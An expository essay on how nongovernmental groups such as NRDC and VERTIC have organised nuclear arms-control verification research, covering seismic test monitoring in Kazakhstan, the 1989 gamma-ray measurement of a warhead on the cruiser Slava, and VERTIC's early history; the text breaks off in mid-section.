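# Nongovernmental organizations as organizers of nuclear verification research: NTI, VERTIC and think tanks

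## What verification research is and why it stalls between treaties

Verification, in arms control, is how one party to an agreement checks whether another is keeping it. Verification research develops the methods, equipment and procedures these checks need, usually long before any diplomat asks for them. Governments do most of it, largely in the laboratories that design nuclear weapons. Since the 1980s, a few private organizations have also done this research, funded it or brought together people who could do it. Two of the best known are the Verification Research, Training and Information Centre (VERTIC), a permanent verification research centre in London, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) in Washington.

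The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, distinguish verification from the monitoring and detection that feed into it. Monitoring is the collection of information. Detection is the analysis that shows how likely it is that something suspicious is happening, and where. Verification is the final, partly political judgement about compliance. Governments negotiate arms control in bursts, and verification research tends to lose money and staff in between.

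### What inspectors have to check

Nuclear agreements deal with test explosions, delivery vehicles (the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry weapons), fissile material (the plutonium and highly enriched uranium that make a nuclear explosion possible) and warheads. Some of these are much easier for an outsider to check than others.

Seismometers can record an underground nuclear test from thousands of kilometres away, but it is hard to tell a small nuclear explosion from an earthquake or a chemical blast. Delivery vehicles are large, so satellites can count silos and submarines, and inspectors can visit the bases. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, relied on both satellites and inspections. Its inspection rules were so detailed that they allowed each team flashlights and "two rolls of adhesive tape," according to the Council on Foreign Relations'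 *Nukes Without Limits*.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already inspects fissile material. It accounts for the nuclear material of the non-nuclear-weapon states, which are all members of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) except the five the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states. Hibbs (2024), in *IAEA Safeguards and Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, noted that the agency could also verify a ban on producing new weapon material. Material that comes out of weapons is harder to inspect, because its form may still reveal how the weapon works.

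Warheads are even harder to verify because they are small enough to travel by truck and sit in an ordinary bunker, where satellites cannot count them. To confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead, an inspector would want to measure the radiation coming out. But a good measurement also reveals how much plutonium is inside, its composition and something of its shape. Owners guard these facts closely, and the NPT forbids nuclear-weapon states to help anyone else make a weapon. The inspector therefore has to be convinced that the warhead is real without learning its design. No treaty between Washington and Moscow has ever required inspectors to follow a warhead through dismantlement.

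Managed access, one of researchers' three main concepts for dealing with this, means rules that let inspectors into a sensitive site while shielding what they may not see. Under New START, for example, inspectors could look at the front end of a missile to count its warheads, but the host could cover the warheads first.

An information barrier is a device that measures a secret object and shows inspectors only a yes-or-no result. Suppose both sides agree that weapon plutonium should contain less than one atom of plutonium-240 for every ten of plutonium-239. A detector in a closed box records the gamma rays, a simple computer works out the ratio, and a green or red lamp comes on. The full spectrum, which could tell a physicist much more, never leaves the box. Both sides must then trust the box, but the inspector may suspect that one built by the host always shows green, and the host may suspect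 that one built by the inspector stores the data.

Warhead authentication means confirming that an object presented as a nuclear warhead is one. The green lamp alone cannot confirm this, because a cheating state could put a lump of the right plutonium in a container and keep its warhead. One remedy is to compare each container with a warhead that inspectors choose at random from a missile on duty, where a fake is unlikely. The barrier stores that warhead's radiation pattern, and the pattern of each container that later arrives for dismantlement has to match it.

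None of this is ready for use in a treaty. The National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2023) rated warhead confirmation techniques, especially those with trusted information barriers, as "not yet mature". Joint American and British work had greatly improved the detection of plutonium passing through a doorway or gate, but a complete system would also have to detect highly enriched uranium and high explosives.

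### Treaties and the gaps between them

The first attempt to ban nuclear tests shows what can happen when the research is late. In 1958 Western and Soviet experts met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a ban, with data from only one fully contained underground test, a 1.7-kiloton American explosion called Rainier. Richards and Zavales (1996) recount in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that the experts had one accepted way of telling explosions from earthquakes, the direction in which the ground first moves. An explosion pushes outward on all sides, so the ground should rise at every distant station, while an earthquake should make it drop at some of them. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events down to one kiloton would take about 650 stations. The experts settled on a British compromise of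 160 to 170 land posts, with a threshold of five kilotons.

New American tests cast doubt on it within months. They suggested that earthquakes as strong as a given explosion were perhaps ten to fifteen times more common than the experts had assumed, which meant many more ambiguous events. In 1963 the three powers banned tests in the air, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, in large part because of doubts about seismology, and six countries carried out over 1,500 of them in the next three decades. Yet Richards and Zavales concluded that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard Washington had wanted in 1963.

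Better seismology in 1963 might have made a full ban on nuclear tests possible. But the ban came almost thirty years after seismology was good enough to verify it, so research alone does not produce treaties.

The next gap also involved a measurement problem. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground tests at 150 kilotons. American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough to detect a violation, and the treaty was not ratified until 1990. By then the Cold War was ending and the two countries were reaching agreements quickly, including the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1987 and the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty in 1991.

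The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions, followed in 1996 but has never entered into force. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, an advocacy group in Washington, described the treaty's status in *The CTBT at 30* (2026). It has 188 signatures, but it still needs ratification by nine more states, including the United States. Its monitoring network operates provisionally and works better than the negotiators expected, but there is still no right to short-notice on-site inspections. In 2026 the United States alleged that China had carried out a very small nuclear test in June 2020. The seismic data are inconclusive, and inspectors cannot visit the site to check.

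New START, which Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed in April 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Inspections stopped in early 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation, citing the war in Ukraine, and stopped complying with the verification and notification provisions, as the Union of Concerned Scientists noted in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026). Russia still kept to the numerical limits.

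### Arms control at the end of 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. President Putin had offered to observe the central limits informally for another year. President Trump at first called this a good idea, but his government never formally answered (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Trump said he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty instead. Russia has said it will stay within the old limits for as long as the United States does, but there are no inspections to verify this.

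The terms the United States wants for a new treaty would make verification harder. According to Liang, the State Department's Thomas DiNanno said in February that future arms control should cover all Russian nuclear weapons, including the tactical ones that New START left out, and address China's growing arsenal. Many of the aircraft and missiles that carry tactical nuclear weapons also carry conventional explosives. Counting delivery vehicles therefore reveals little about the tactical weapons, and inspectors would have to verify the warheads directly, using the methods that the National Academies found immature. Defense Daily's *NNSA Won’t Have Tech to Verify Russian Nuke Forces In Time* reported a Government Accountability Office finding that some of the new verification technology might be ready only for the treaty after next.

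The NPT's members meet every few years to review the treaty, and their 2026 conference in New York ended on 22 May without an outcome document, the third failure in a row. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) traced much of the deadlock to one sentence in the draft, which stated that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. American delegates insisted on the sentence. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, also attributed the failure to a single regional issue, like the failures in 2015 and 2022, although the conference president said that more than one section lacked consensus.

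On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". The Arms Control Association reported in *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) that their statement contained no steps towards limits on arsenals, and Reuters, in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), found no timetable either. As of December 2026 there are no negotiations. More promisingly, Xi's own statement before the meeting left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts. China still has less reason than they do to accept limits, since it has more than 600 warheads and they have more than 5,000 each, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Kimball was unimpressed by the promise of dialogue, pointing out in the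 Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the five recognised nuclear powers have had a formal dialogue since 2010 with no tangible results on disarmament.

### Why research sags in the gaps

During treaty negotiations, negotiators need research answers by a set date, and ministers will pay for them. When the negotiations end, verification research has to compete for money with work that is in more immediate demand. The National Academies described the arms control portfolio of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that runs the American weapons laboratories, as "modest", and urged it to keep the work going "regardless of the international environment". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defense Science Board* quoted a 2014 memo in which the leaders of a Pentagon advisory task force wrote that closing the gaps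 in nuclear monitoring would take "a level of commitment and sustainment we don't normally do well without a crisis". More recently, the Federation of American Scientists warned in *The Aftermath* that funding cuts at the State Department, the NNSA's nonproliferation office and the office of the Director of National Intelligence had reduced the capacity to carry out any successor to New START.

This matters because the research is slow. The National Academies' interim report *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021) put the planning horizon for some of the most important problems at 10 to 20 years. By comparison, New START was in force for 15 years. A government that starts the research when talks begin will probably finish it too late.

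Secrecy also limits verification research. The weapons laboratories hold the warheads, the data and the security clearances, so they largely decide which questions outsiders can study. There are good reasons for this, but it makes errors harder to catch. After the Rainier test, according to Richards and Zavales, the US Atomic Energy Commission announced that instruments had picked up the explosion no more than 400 kilometres away. Scientists who knew this was wrong protested, and the commission raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres. Even that was doubtful, since the record from the distant station showed many similar wiggles on the same day. The National Academies have recommended a test site for warhead verification that university, industrial and foreign researchers could use.

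Non-nuclear-weapon states are in the weakest position because they have no warheads to practise on and are not allowed to learn how one works. Yet a disarmament agreement would also need their confidence. Hibbs argued that these states forgo nuclear weapons partly because they expect eventual disarmament. Russia and China are missing for other reasons. The National Academies found no persistent joint research on verification methods that involved either country.

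Hibbs addressed the objection that nobody should pay for tools to verify a disarmament that no one is planning. Part of his answer was inertia, since European governments had decided to fund the work more than a decade before, when the continent looked safer. His better reason was that rivals stepped back from an arms race in the 1980s and could do so again at short notice. This seems right, but it is an argument for keeping a capability alive and does not settle how much to spend on it.

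### Private actors and their leverage

Several kinds of private groups work in this field. An advocacy group, such as the Arms Control Association, tries to change policy through publications, lobbying and statements to diplomats. A research centre such as VERTIC employs specialists to study how verification could work. University groups, like Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, also have laboratories and students. A grant-making foundation pays others to do the work, while an operating foundation spends its money mainly on projects it designs and runs itself, which is roughly how NTI works. In practice these categories overlap. Private groups can also take part in government-funded work. The research on disarmament that Hibbs described, for example, came from a consortium that included VERTIC and had support from the British and Norwegian governments.

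The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva is a UN body rather than a private one, but most of its funding comes from voluntary contributions, so it has to raise money for its projects much as a nonprofit does.

These organizations may have leverage, meaning the power to change what a government or company does, though none of them can sign a treaty or order a laboratory to let people in. This leverage can come from ideas, money, access, convening or continuity, and a group may have plenty of one and none of another.

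Ideas count as leverage when a government adopts a method or proposal that began outside it, which often happens slowly. In 2005 the Arms Control Association and other private experts suggested that nuclear-weapon states adopt confidence-building measures at their test sites to show that they were doing nothing forbidden there. Some governments dismissed the suggestion as premature, and Kimball was still arguing for it in October 2026.

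Money is easier to trace. Its contribution is work that would not have happened without the grant, and one rough test is whether that work stops when the grant does. Access means getting to a site, an object or a set of data that a government controls. A private group can ask for access, but an official has to approve it, so at least part of the credit belongs to that official.

Convening means bringing together parties who would not or could not call the meeting themselves. Diplomats call dialogue among private experts from rival states Track II, and dialogue that also includes officials Track 1.5. A government that would lose face by proposing talks can send a retired general to a conference with little political risk. It is usually hard to tell whether anything he hears there reaches a minister.

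Continuity means that the same people, files and instruments are still available when governments resume negotiations. It may be the most important form of leverage in a field where problems take 10 to 20 years and the gaps between treaties are long. It is also the hardest to prove, because nobody can observe what would have happened during a gap without the organization.

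## A private American group monitors Soviet nuclear tests and warheads, 1986 to 1989

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismometers around the main nuclear test site in each country. Lawyers had set up NRDC in 1970, and it often sued the US government over environmental rules. Six weeks after the agreement, it had a team from American universities recording ground motion less than 200 kilometres from the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. This was the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet test site. Three years later NRDC's scientists placed a radiation detector above a Soviet nuclear warhead.

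The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had stopped nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration declined, partly on the grounds that nobody could verify a halt. NRDC wanted a test ban and set out to show that this objection was wrong.

### The agreement of 28 May 1986

Thomas Cochran, a physicist at NRDC, got the idea while compiling reference books on nuclear arsenals. He wanted to know how many American tests the government had never announced, and he could have counted them with seismometers around the Nevada Test Site. But he realised that nobody would fund a project that monitored only American tests, as he recalled in the CNDSI Oral History Project's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026), and a colleague suggested monitoring tests in both countries. In January 1986 he drafted identical letters to Reagan and Gorbachev. A Soviet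 diplomat in Washington insisted that the letters also call on the United States to join the moratorium, and the attempt failed.

The proposal then moved through scientists' personal contacts. Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton, knew Evgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Soviet academy and a friend of Gorbachev. In October 1985 Velikhov had told him that the Soviet Union would let foreigners set up seismometers around Semipalatinsk, according to *How physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped end the US-Soviet nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025). The Soviet offer therefore came before Cochran's letters, although Cochran designed the two-country project. He presented his plan at a workshop that Velikhov and von Hippel held in Moscow in May 1986. On 28 May Velikhov and NRDC's chairman, Adrian DeWind, signed an agreement for three stations in each country.

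Accounts differ on how much authority Velikhov had to sign. In a talk the following year, *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, Cochran (1987) said that Velikhov had obtained government approval for the basic idea. In 2026, Cochran said that Velikhov never received all the permissions he needed. Von Hippel and colleagues described strong opposition in the Politburo. In a Russian history of the project, *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests*, Amramina and Pilipenko (2018) wrote that the Soviet defence ministry and the ministry responsible for nuclear weapons also opposed monitoring agreements with the United States. Velikhov probably had approval in principle and went ahead before his opponents could settle the details.

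The gap in his authority soon became clear when the American team reached Moscow in early July with 20 tons of equipment and learned that it could not go to the test site area. To resolve this, Cochran and Velikhov signed a memorandum stating that recording nuclear tests was "not necessary to the success of the joint research". The team set up its first station on 9 July, but it would lose a good deal of data because of the concession.

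On the American side, DeWind had briefed the deputy secretary of state before the workshop and received a short letter that neither endorsed nor opposed the trip. NRDC got its export licence in just over a week.

NRDC also raised money quickly, collecting about $1 million in three weeks by Cochran's 1987 account. He later recalled a larger sum, half a million dollars from each of three foundations after a single meeting in New York. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) lists the main donors as the MacArthur Foundation, the Carnegie Corporation of New York, the Ploughshares Fund, the W. Alton Jones Foundation, the J. M. Kaplan Fund, the Columbia Foundation and one anonymous giver. NRDC put its own first-year costs at $2.4 million in its *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986). The Soviet side built the permanent stations in Kazakhstan,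 including the power lines and living quarters.

### How the stations worked

The three Kazakh stations, at Karkaralinsk, Bayanaul and Karasu, formed a triangle around the test site. Jonathan Berger and James Brune of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in San Diego led the field teams, and Charles Archambeau of the University of Colorado directed the research. The teams began with portable instruments on the surface, mostly on loan from Scripps, while Soviet crews drilled holes 70 to 100 metres deep into granite for more sensitive seismometers. The ground is quieter at that depth, so instruments can detect weaker signals.

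NRDC claimed that the borehole instruments would detect explosions on the test site as small as a few tons of explosive. This was slightly optimistic. Amramina and Pilipenko put the threshold for reliable detection with three stations at roughly 10 tons, still less than a thousandth of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

In 1958, the Geneva experts relied only on the direction of the first ground movement to tell explosions from earthquakes. By the 1980s, seismologists also used other signs. An explosion is over almost instantly, while an earthquake is a slower slip along a fault that shears the rock sideways. An explosion therefore tends to produce more high-frequency vibration, and stronger waves through the Earth's body relative to those along its surface. Seismologists combine these signs with the depth of the event, because many earthquakes start deeper than anyone can drill. High frequencies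 fade with distance, which is one reason to want stations inside the country being monitored.

High-frequency vibrations also help detect tests hidden by decoupling, in which a country explodes a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. The United States tried this in a Mississippi salt mine in 1966. The cavity weakened low-frequency vibrations by a factor of about 60, compared with a predicted 200, and weakened high-frequency vibrations even less. Archambeau and two colleagues had calculated that 40 high-frequency stations, 25 of them inside the Soviet Union, could verify a ban on tests above one kiloton (the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT), even if the Soviets tried to muffle them.

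Estimating the size of an explosion, its yield, takes two steps, which van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, set out in detail. First, seismologists work out a magnitude from the P wave, the compressional wave that usually arrives first:

magnitude = log(A/T) + C

Here A is the largest swing in the first few seconds of the recording, T is the time that one cycle of the wave takes, and C corrects for distance. Averaging over many stations reduces the error. The second step turns magnitude into yield, using constants *a* and *b* from past explosions of known size:

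magnitude = *a* + *b* log(yield) + bias

The bias term caused most of the trouble. The American constants came mainly from Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the P wave. The rock under Kazakhstan absorbs less, so the same bomb produces a larger signal there. In 1965, the United States had seen how large this effect could be when it exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

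In 1977 an Air Force review panel accepted that estimates of Soviet test yields needed correcting, but it recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested. Some Soviet tests therefore still appeared to exceed the 150-kiloton limit of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. Between 1981 and 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

The Kazakh stations could help settle this without recording any Soviet tests. A seismic wave loses the same share of its strength from Nevada to Kazakhstan as in the other direction, and the US government knew the yields of its own tests. Recording Nevada explosions from Kazakhstan therefore measured the missing correction. Cochran said the early data were consistent with Soviet compliance. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reached the same conclusion from a wider set of studies.

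Stations inside the country could also reduce random error. The American method had an uncertainty factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Combining independent methods divides the logarithm of that factor by the square root of the number of methods, so three methods that each have an uncertainty factor of 2 have a combined factor of about 1.5. One of the best additional signals, the Lg wave, travels through the Earth's crust and is hard to record from overseas because it fades quickly under oceans.

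### Three chemical explosions in September 1987

The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in February 1987 and ordered the Americans to switch off their instruments during tests. A military official flew to each station a few days before a test to seal the equipment, and an official had to visit again before it could be restarted. In the first two months the stations lost about half their operating time. The shutdown orders also gave NRDC formal advance notice of Soviet tests, which Moscow had not previously announced.

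A second agreement, in June 1987, allowed the stations to be calibrated with ordinary explosives. In early September the two teams set off two charges of 10 tons and one of 20 tons, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Agreements Yield New Seismic Data* (1987). They chose these sizes to imitate a one-kiloton nuclear test muffled by a cavity. If the cavity weakens the signal by a factor of 70, the figure Cochran used in an interview with the sociologist Metta Spencer (*Tom Cochran (NRDC), 1995*), a one-kiloton bomb should look like an unmuffled explosion of about 14 tons.

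All three explosions produced strong signals, including the high frequencies the team was looking for. Archambeau concluded that seismometers could detect such a blast from well beyond 1,000 kilometres away, and could detect a muffled one-kiloton test at the Soviet site over an area of more than 3 million square kilometres.

By luck, waves from an earthquake south of New Zealand reached the instruments about a minute before those from one of the 10-ton charges. Some observers thought the explosion had gone off early, but a seismologist from San Diego recognised a distant earthquake at once. The explosion's higher frequencies stand out clearly on the recording.

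This was good evidence that nearby stations could detect small explosions, but weaker evidence of how a whole monitoring network would perform, because the teams knew when and roughly where to look and the 1,000-kilometre range was extrapolated from much closer stations. Monitors would also have to tell a muffled bomb from a mining blast, which is harder than telling it from an earthquake because both are explosions. The June agreement provided for five stations more than 1,000 kilometres from the test site to check the longer range. Unlike the first three, these could keep recording during Soviet nuclear tests.

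### Washington's conditions

NRDC called itself an "honest broker" between the two governments and said it was willing to hand the project over to the United States. In October 1986 it and the Soviet academy agreed to encourage a nongovernmental group of British seismologists to join, with the geologist Jeremy Leggett among the organizers. NRDC's claim to be a broker was only partly convincing, because the agreement's stated purpose was to demonstrate that verification was no obstacle to a test ban. NRDC had therefore committed itself to an answer before it had any data. The measurements, made by experienced university seismologists, could still be sound, but officials who opposed a ban had some reason to see NRDC as an opponent.

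They mainly used visa conditions. The administration would let Soviet seismologists visit the American stations only if they first watched a nuclear explosion in Nevada and a demonstration of CORRTEX, its preferred way of measuring yield. To use CORRTEX, engineers drill a hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens shows how fast the shock is travelling. Engineers can estimate the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock.

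The Soviet government refused because a method for measuring large, announced tests had little to do with a ban on all tests. Its seismologists received visas for seven days in November 1986 and spent the visit in California, where they used slides, rock samples and maps to choose three sites around the Nevada Test Site. They applied again in February 1987 and faced the same conditions. Cochran told Spencer that the dispute ended after NRDC threatened to sue and Congress changed the law slightly. By early 1988 a matching network was running in Nevada and California, and Soviet engineers installed their own recording system at one of the stations.

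The administration defended CORRTEX on technical grounds, expecting results within a factor of 1.3, compared with the factor of two that officials usually quoted for seismology. Van der Vink and Paine pointed out that the comparison was unequal because CORRTEX needed detailed knowledge of the rock and the bomb's position, and seismic estimates would also improve with similar information. Near the treaty limit, a one-metre error in the distance between the bomb and the point where the cable was crushed changed the result by about 50 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment found that CORRTEX would not be significantly better than well-calibrated seismology.

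CORRTEX also could not detect a secret test, because inspectors had to know where to drill. Some officials saw this as an advantage. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post on nuclear arms control, wrote in 1988 that time spent on such irrelevant techniques would make it easier to "stave off" demands for a full ban. Because Gaffney opposed the ban, his statement is the best evidence that the technical dispute was partly a delaying tactic.

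### What the governments did next

In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for a year for all but the smallest nuclear tests. During the debate, Representative Edward Markey showed the House the first seismogram from Kazakhstan. NRDC said that its project had led to the vote, but the station had been running for only a month, on temporary instruments, and could not yet have shown that a ban was verifiable. The Soviet decision to let Americans in probably mattered more. NRDC reported that moderate members saw it as a sign of changing Soviet attitudes. The measure was dropped in negotiations with the Senate a few days before Reagan and Gorbachev met in Iceland that October.

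The two governments agreed in September 1987 to resume negotiations on testing, beginning with better verification of the existing limits. Physics Today suggested that the NRDC project "may have helped". The agreement led in 1988 to the official Joint Verification Experiment, in which each country let the other's experts measure a nuclear explosion at its test site.

CORRTEX gave two embarrassing readings of the Nevada explosion, about 155 and 163 kilotons, both above the legal limit, according to a newspaper report that van der Vink and Paine cited. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant seismic stations had correctly measured 140 kilotons. The CORRTEX readings were still within the method's stated margin of error, as van der Vink and Paine acknowledged. The Soviet half of the experiment took place at Semipalatinsk on 14 September 1988, while four of the new stations from the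 NRDC agreement were in operation. Cochran (1990) complained to the Senate, in *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols*, that Washington kept the official results secret although Moscow did not object to their release.

It is hard to say how much credit NRDC deserves for the official experiment. NRDC's project had shown that Soviet officials would accept foreign instruments near a test site, and Viktor Mikhailov, a Soviet weapons scientist who took part in the experiment, had attended the 1986 workshop. But Reagan had invited Soviet experts to a CORRTEX demonstration before NRDC signed its agreement, and the experiment gave his administration much of what it had already wanted.

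The stations are a clearer success. In April 1988 a consortium of American universities called IRIS and the US Geological Survey set up a joint programme with the Soviet academy, and Congress paid for it. Christopher Paine, then on Senator Edward Kennedy's staff, helped secure the money. Cochran told Spencer that the programme put new instruments next to the old ones and kept the same Scripps team because the government did not want to be seen taking over NRDC's stations. By 1993 the programme had 11 stations operating in the former Soviet Union and was installing seven more.

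The 1990 verification protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty named two of the sites in the 1987 agreement, Arti and Obninsk, among the three Soviet stations that the United States could use to measure yields. The United States had proposed a station at Obninsk in 1979, but backed out after the Soviet Union accepted, because of export controls imposed over the war in Afghanistan. NRDC's programme installed one there nine years later.

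### A warhead on the cruiser *Slava*

The next project began on a flight from Nevada, when Cochran and Velikhov discussed what to do after the seismic work. A Soviet colleague had told Velikhov that an instrument could detect nuclear warheads on ships from a mile away. Cochran did not believe it and proposed an experiment.

The question mattered in the strategic arms negotiations. Moscow wanted limits on nuclear cruise missiles at sea and believed that inspectors could verify them. Washington argued that these missiles were too small and too easy to hide. The US Navy also refused to let Soviet inspectors aboard its ships or reveal which ones carried nuclear weapons.

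Velikhov obtained a ship and a real warhead, over the objections of Yuli Khariton, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb programme. NRDC assembled the American team and bought its detectors for what Cochran later remembered as $100,000. On 5 July 1989 the scientists boarded the cruiser *Slava* off Yalta, in the Black Sea. Their hosts told them the ship carried one nuclear cruise missile and showed them which launcher held it. According to *The Black Sea Experiment* (Fetter and von Hippel, 1990), neither government had knowingly let outsiders bring such a precise gamma-ray detector close to one of its warheads before.

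The detector was a crystal of very pure germanium, about six centimetres long. Radioactive isotopes emit gamma rays at characteristic energies, and germanium can distinguish energies that lie close together. The team placed the detector on the launcher, about 73 centimetres from the warhead, for a total of 24 minutes. It recorded 393 gamma rays per second there, compared with 36 on the adjacent empty launcher and 11 on the deck about 30 metres away. The spectrum contained clear lines from uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the two main materials of nuclear weapons.

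Identifying the warhead's plutonium and uranium quickly became harder with distance. Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990), in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*, estimated that a ten-minute measurement could identify both materials from up to about four metres above the warhead. From the side of the launcher, the limit fell to three metres for plutonium and 1.5 metres for uranium. Counting all gamma rays together, without separating their energies, would not have extended the range much, because natural radiation varied too widely across the ship.

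Soviet scientists tried other instruments. A large gamma-ray detector on a ship passing alongside failed to find the warhead. Neutron detectors on a helicopter did much better, registering a signal from as far as 76 metres, though this was still far short of a mile. Plutonium gives off neutrons spontaneously, and there are few natural neutrons to obscure the signal.

The *Slava* was also an easy ship to inspect, because its launchers stood above the deck without shielding and everyone knew which one was loaded. A navy trying to cheat could add shielding or move a warhead below deck, although Fetter and colleagues thought that inspectors could detect extra shielding around a launcher and that moving a missile at sea would be difficult. The experiment showed that inspectors could confirm a warhead in a known place, but not that they could find a hidden one.

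Secrecy was the other concern. Fetter and colleagues tried to reconstruct the warhead from the spectrum and concluded that such inspections do not reveal detailed design information. But the Americans did learn from the spectrum that almost all the uranium in the warhead was highly enriched, and that there was hardly any heavy metal between it and the detector. Traces of uranium-232 also showed that the Soviet Union had put uranium from its reactors back into weapons production. A weapons laboratory might well object to revealing even this much, which an information barrier would have hidden.

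The experiment had no visible effect on the treaty. In September 1989 the two governments agreed to set the cruise missile dispute aside and continue the rest of the negotiations. In 1991 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev removed tactical nuclear weapons from their ships through parallel unilateral announcements that did not depend on detectors. Cochran had urged both governments to do this, and General Colin Powell had replied that it was impossible. When Spencer asked whose initiative the removal had been, Cochran said he did not know.

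### How much influence did the scientists have?

In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), a history of the scientists and doctors who worked across the Cold War divide, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued that their contacts helped to change Soviet policy, including on nuclear testing. The centralized Soviet system made this easier in one respect, because a proposal that won over the leader could quickly become policy. Cochran's experience supports this. He told Spencer that in the Gorbachev years NRDC had much better access to decision-makers in Moscow, through Velikhov, than in Washington.

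But access to Gorbachev's circle also made the group dependent on it. The Soviet moratorium was already in place when the project began, and the project did not prevent it from ending. Velikhov used the visits to promote Gorbachev's policy of openness, and the Soviet military could switch off the stations at any time. NRDC seems to have given Soviet reformers a way to act on what they already wanted, rather than changing their minds.

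Van der Vink and Paine looked mainly at Washington and thought evidence had less influence. They thought the main obstacle to further limits was that several administrations wanted to keep testing, not that verification was infeasible. The institutions that judged whether a ban was verifiable were opposed to it. Both men had a stake, since van der Vink worked for IRIS and Paine had moved to NRDC. Still, Gaffney's statement supports their view, as does the White House's rejection in 1987 of a proposal from members of Congress to install 12 government stations in the Soviet Union, even as it complained that seismologists lacked data from there.

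If they are right, better measurements could not have persuaded the administration, but they could still take away one of its public arguments. After interviewing seismologists who took part, Amramina and Pilipenko similarly concluded that specialists already knew most of the results, including the difference between the rock in Nevada and Kazakhstan, and that the project's main achievement was to demonstrate them to politicians and the public.

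The United States eventually stopped testing after Congress passed a moratorium in 1992. Von Hippel and colleagues linked that law to the Kazakh stations. The link is plausible but weakly supported, and two of the four authors had helped to organize the project. In the six years before the moratorium, protesters in Kazakhstan had also forced the Semipalatinsk site to close, the Soviet Union had collapsed, and Russia and France had both suspended their tests.

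## VERTIC, a permanent verification research centre in London

NRDC worked on seismology for a single campaign, then handed its stations over to a programme funded by Congress. VERTIC, a charity in London, began during the same dispute over a test ban and has worked on verification ever since. In October 2024 it had 13 staff and got most of its money from foreign ministries.

### Origins in the test ban dispute

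Jeremy Leggett, a geologist at Imperial College London, set up the centre in 1986 as the Verification Technology Information Centre and ran it part-time until 1989. He wanted to show how governments could verify arms control treaties. Findlay (2000), then VERTIC's director, wrote in *Verifiability of the CTBT* that the centre began with the narrower question of whether a future test ban could be verified.

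The British government was already studying verification, partly in secret. In February 1986 a member of Parliament asked why the Ministry of Defence would not disclose how many people worked on it. The minister, Norman Lamont, cited national security but said that 29 staff were working on unclassified seismology, according to Hansard (1986), the official record of Parliament. Another ministerial answer, in Hansard's *Test Ban Treaty*, put government spending on unclassified seismology at £1.5 million for 1985–86. A small private centre could publish all its findings, though it could not match that budget.

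VERTIC probably grew out of the group of British seismologists whom NRDC wanted in its project, but the only firm evidence for this is that Leggett helped to organize both. He did so in the same year and with the same question in mind. Findlay did not mention the group when he explained VERTIC's origins, and VERTIC did not mention it in its own later history.

By 2000 the centre had its present name, in which "research" and "training" replaced "technology". It had also taken up more subjects. UIA's directory entry, *Verification Research, Training and Information Centre (VERTIC)*, lists accreditation to the UN climate convention and membership of a European network of climate groups. VERTIC later hired lawyers to help governments write their treaty obligations into national law, mostly on biological weapons. Another small team trains officials and shipping companies to apply the UN sanctions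 on North Korea. By 2024 none of VERTIC's projects was about climate.

### The Chinese test of 5 October 1993

At 3 a.m. British time on 5 October 1993, China exploded a nuclear device underground at Lop Nor, its test site in the far west of the country. Within three hours, VERTIC had announced the test, given a range for the yield, the location and the orientation of the shaft, and commented on the politics. Andreas Persbo, a later director, gave this account in an essay for VERTIC.

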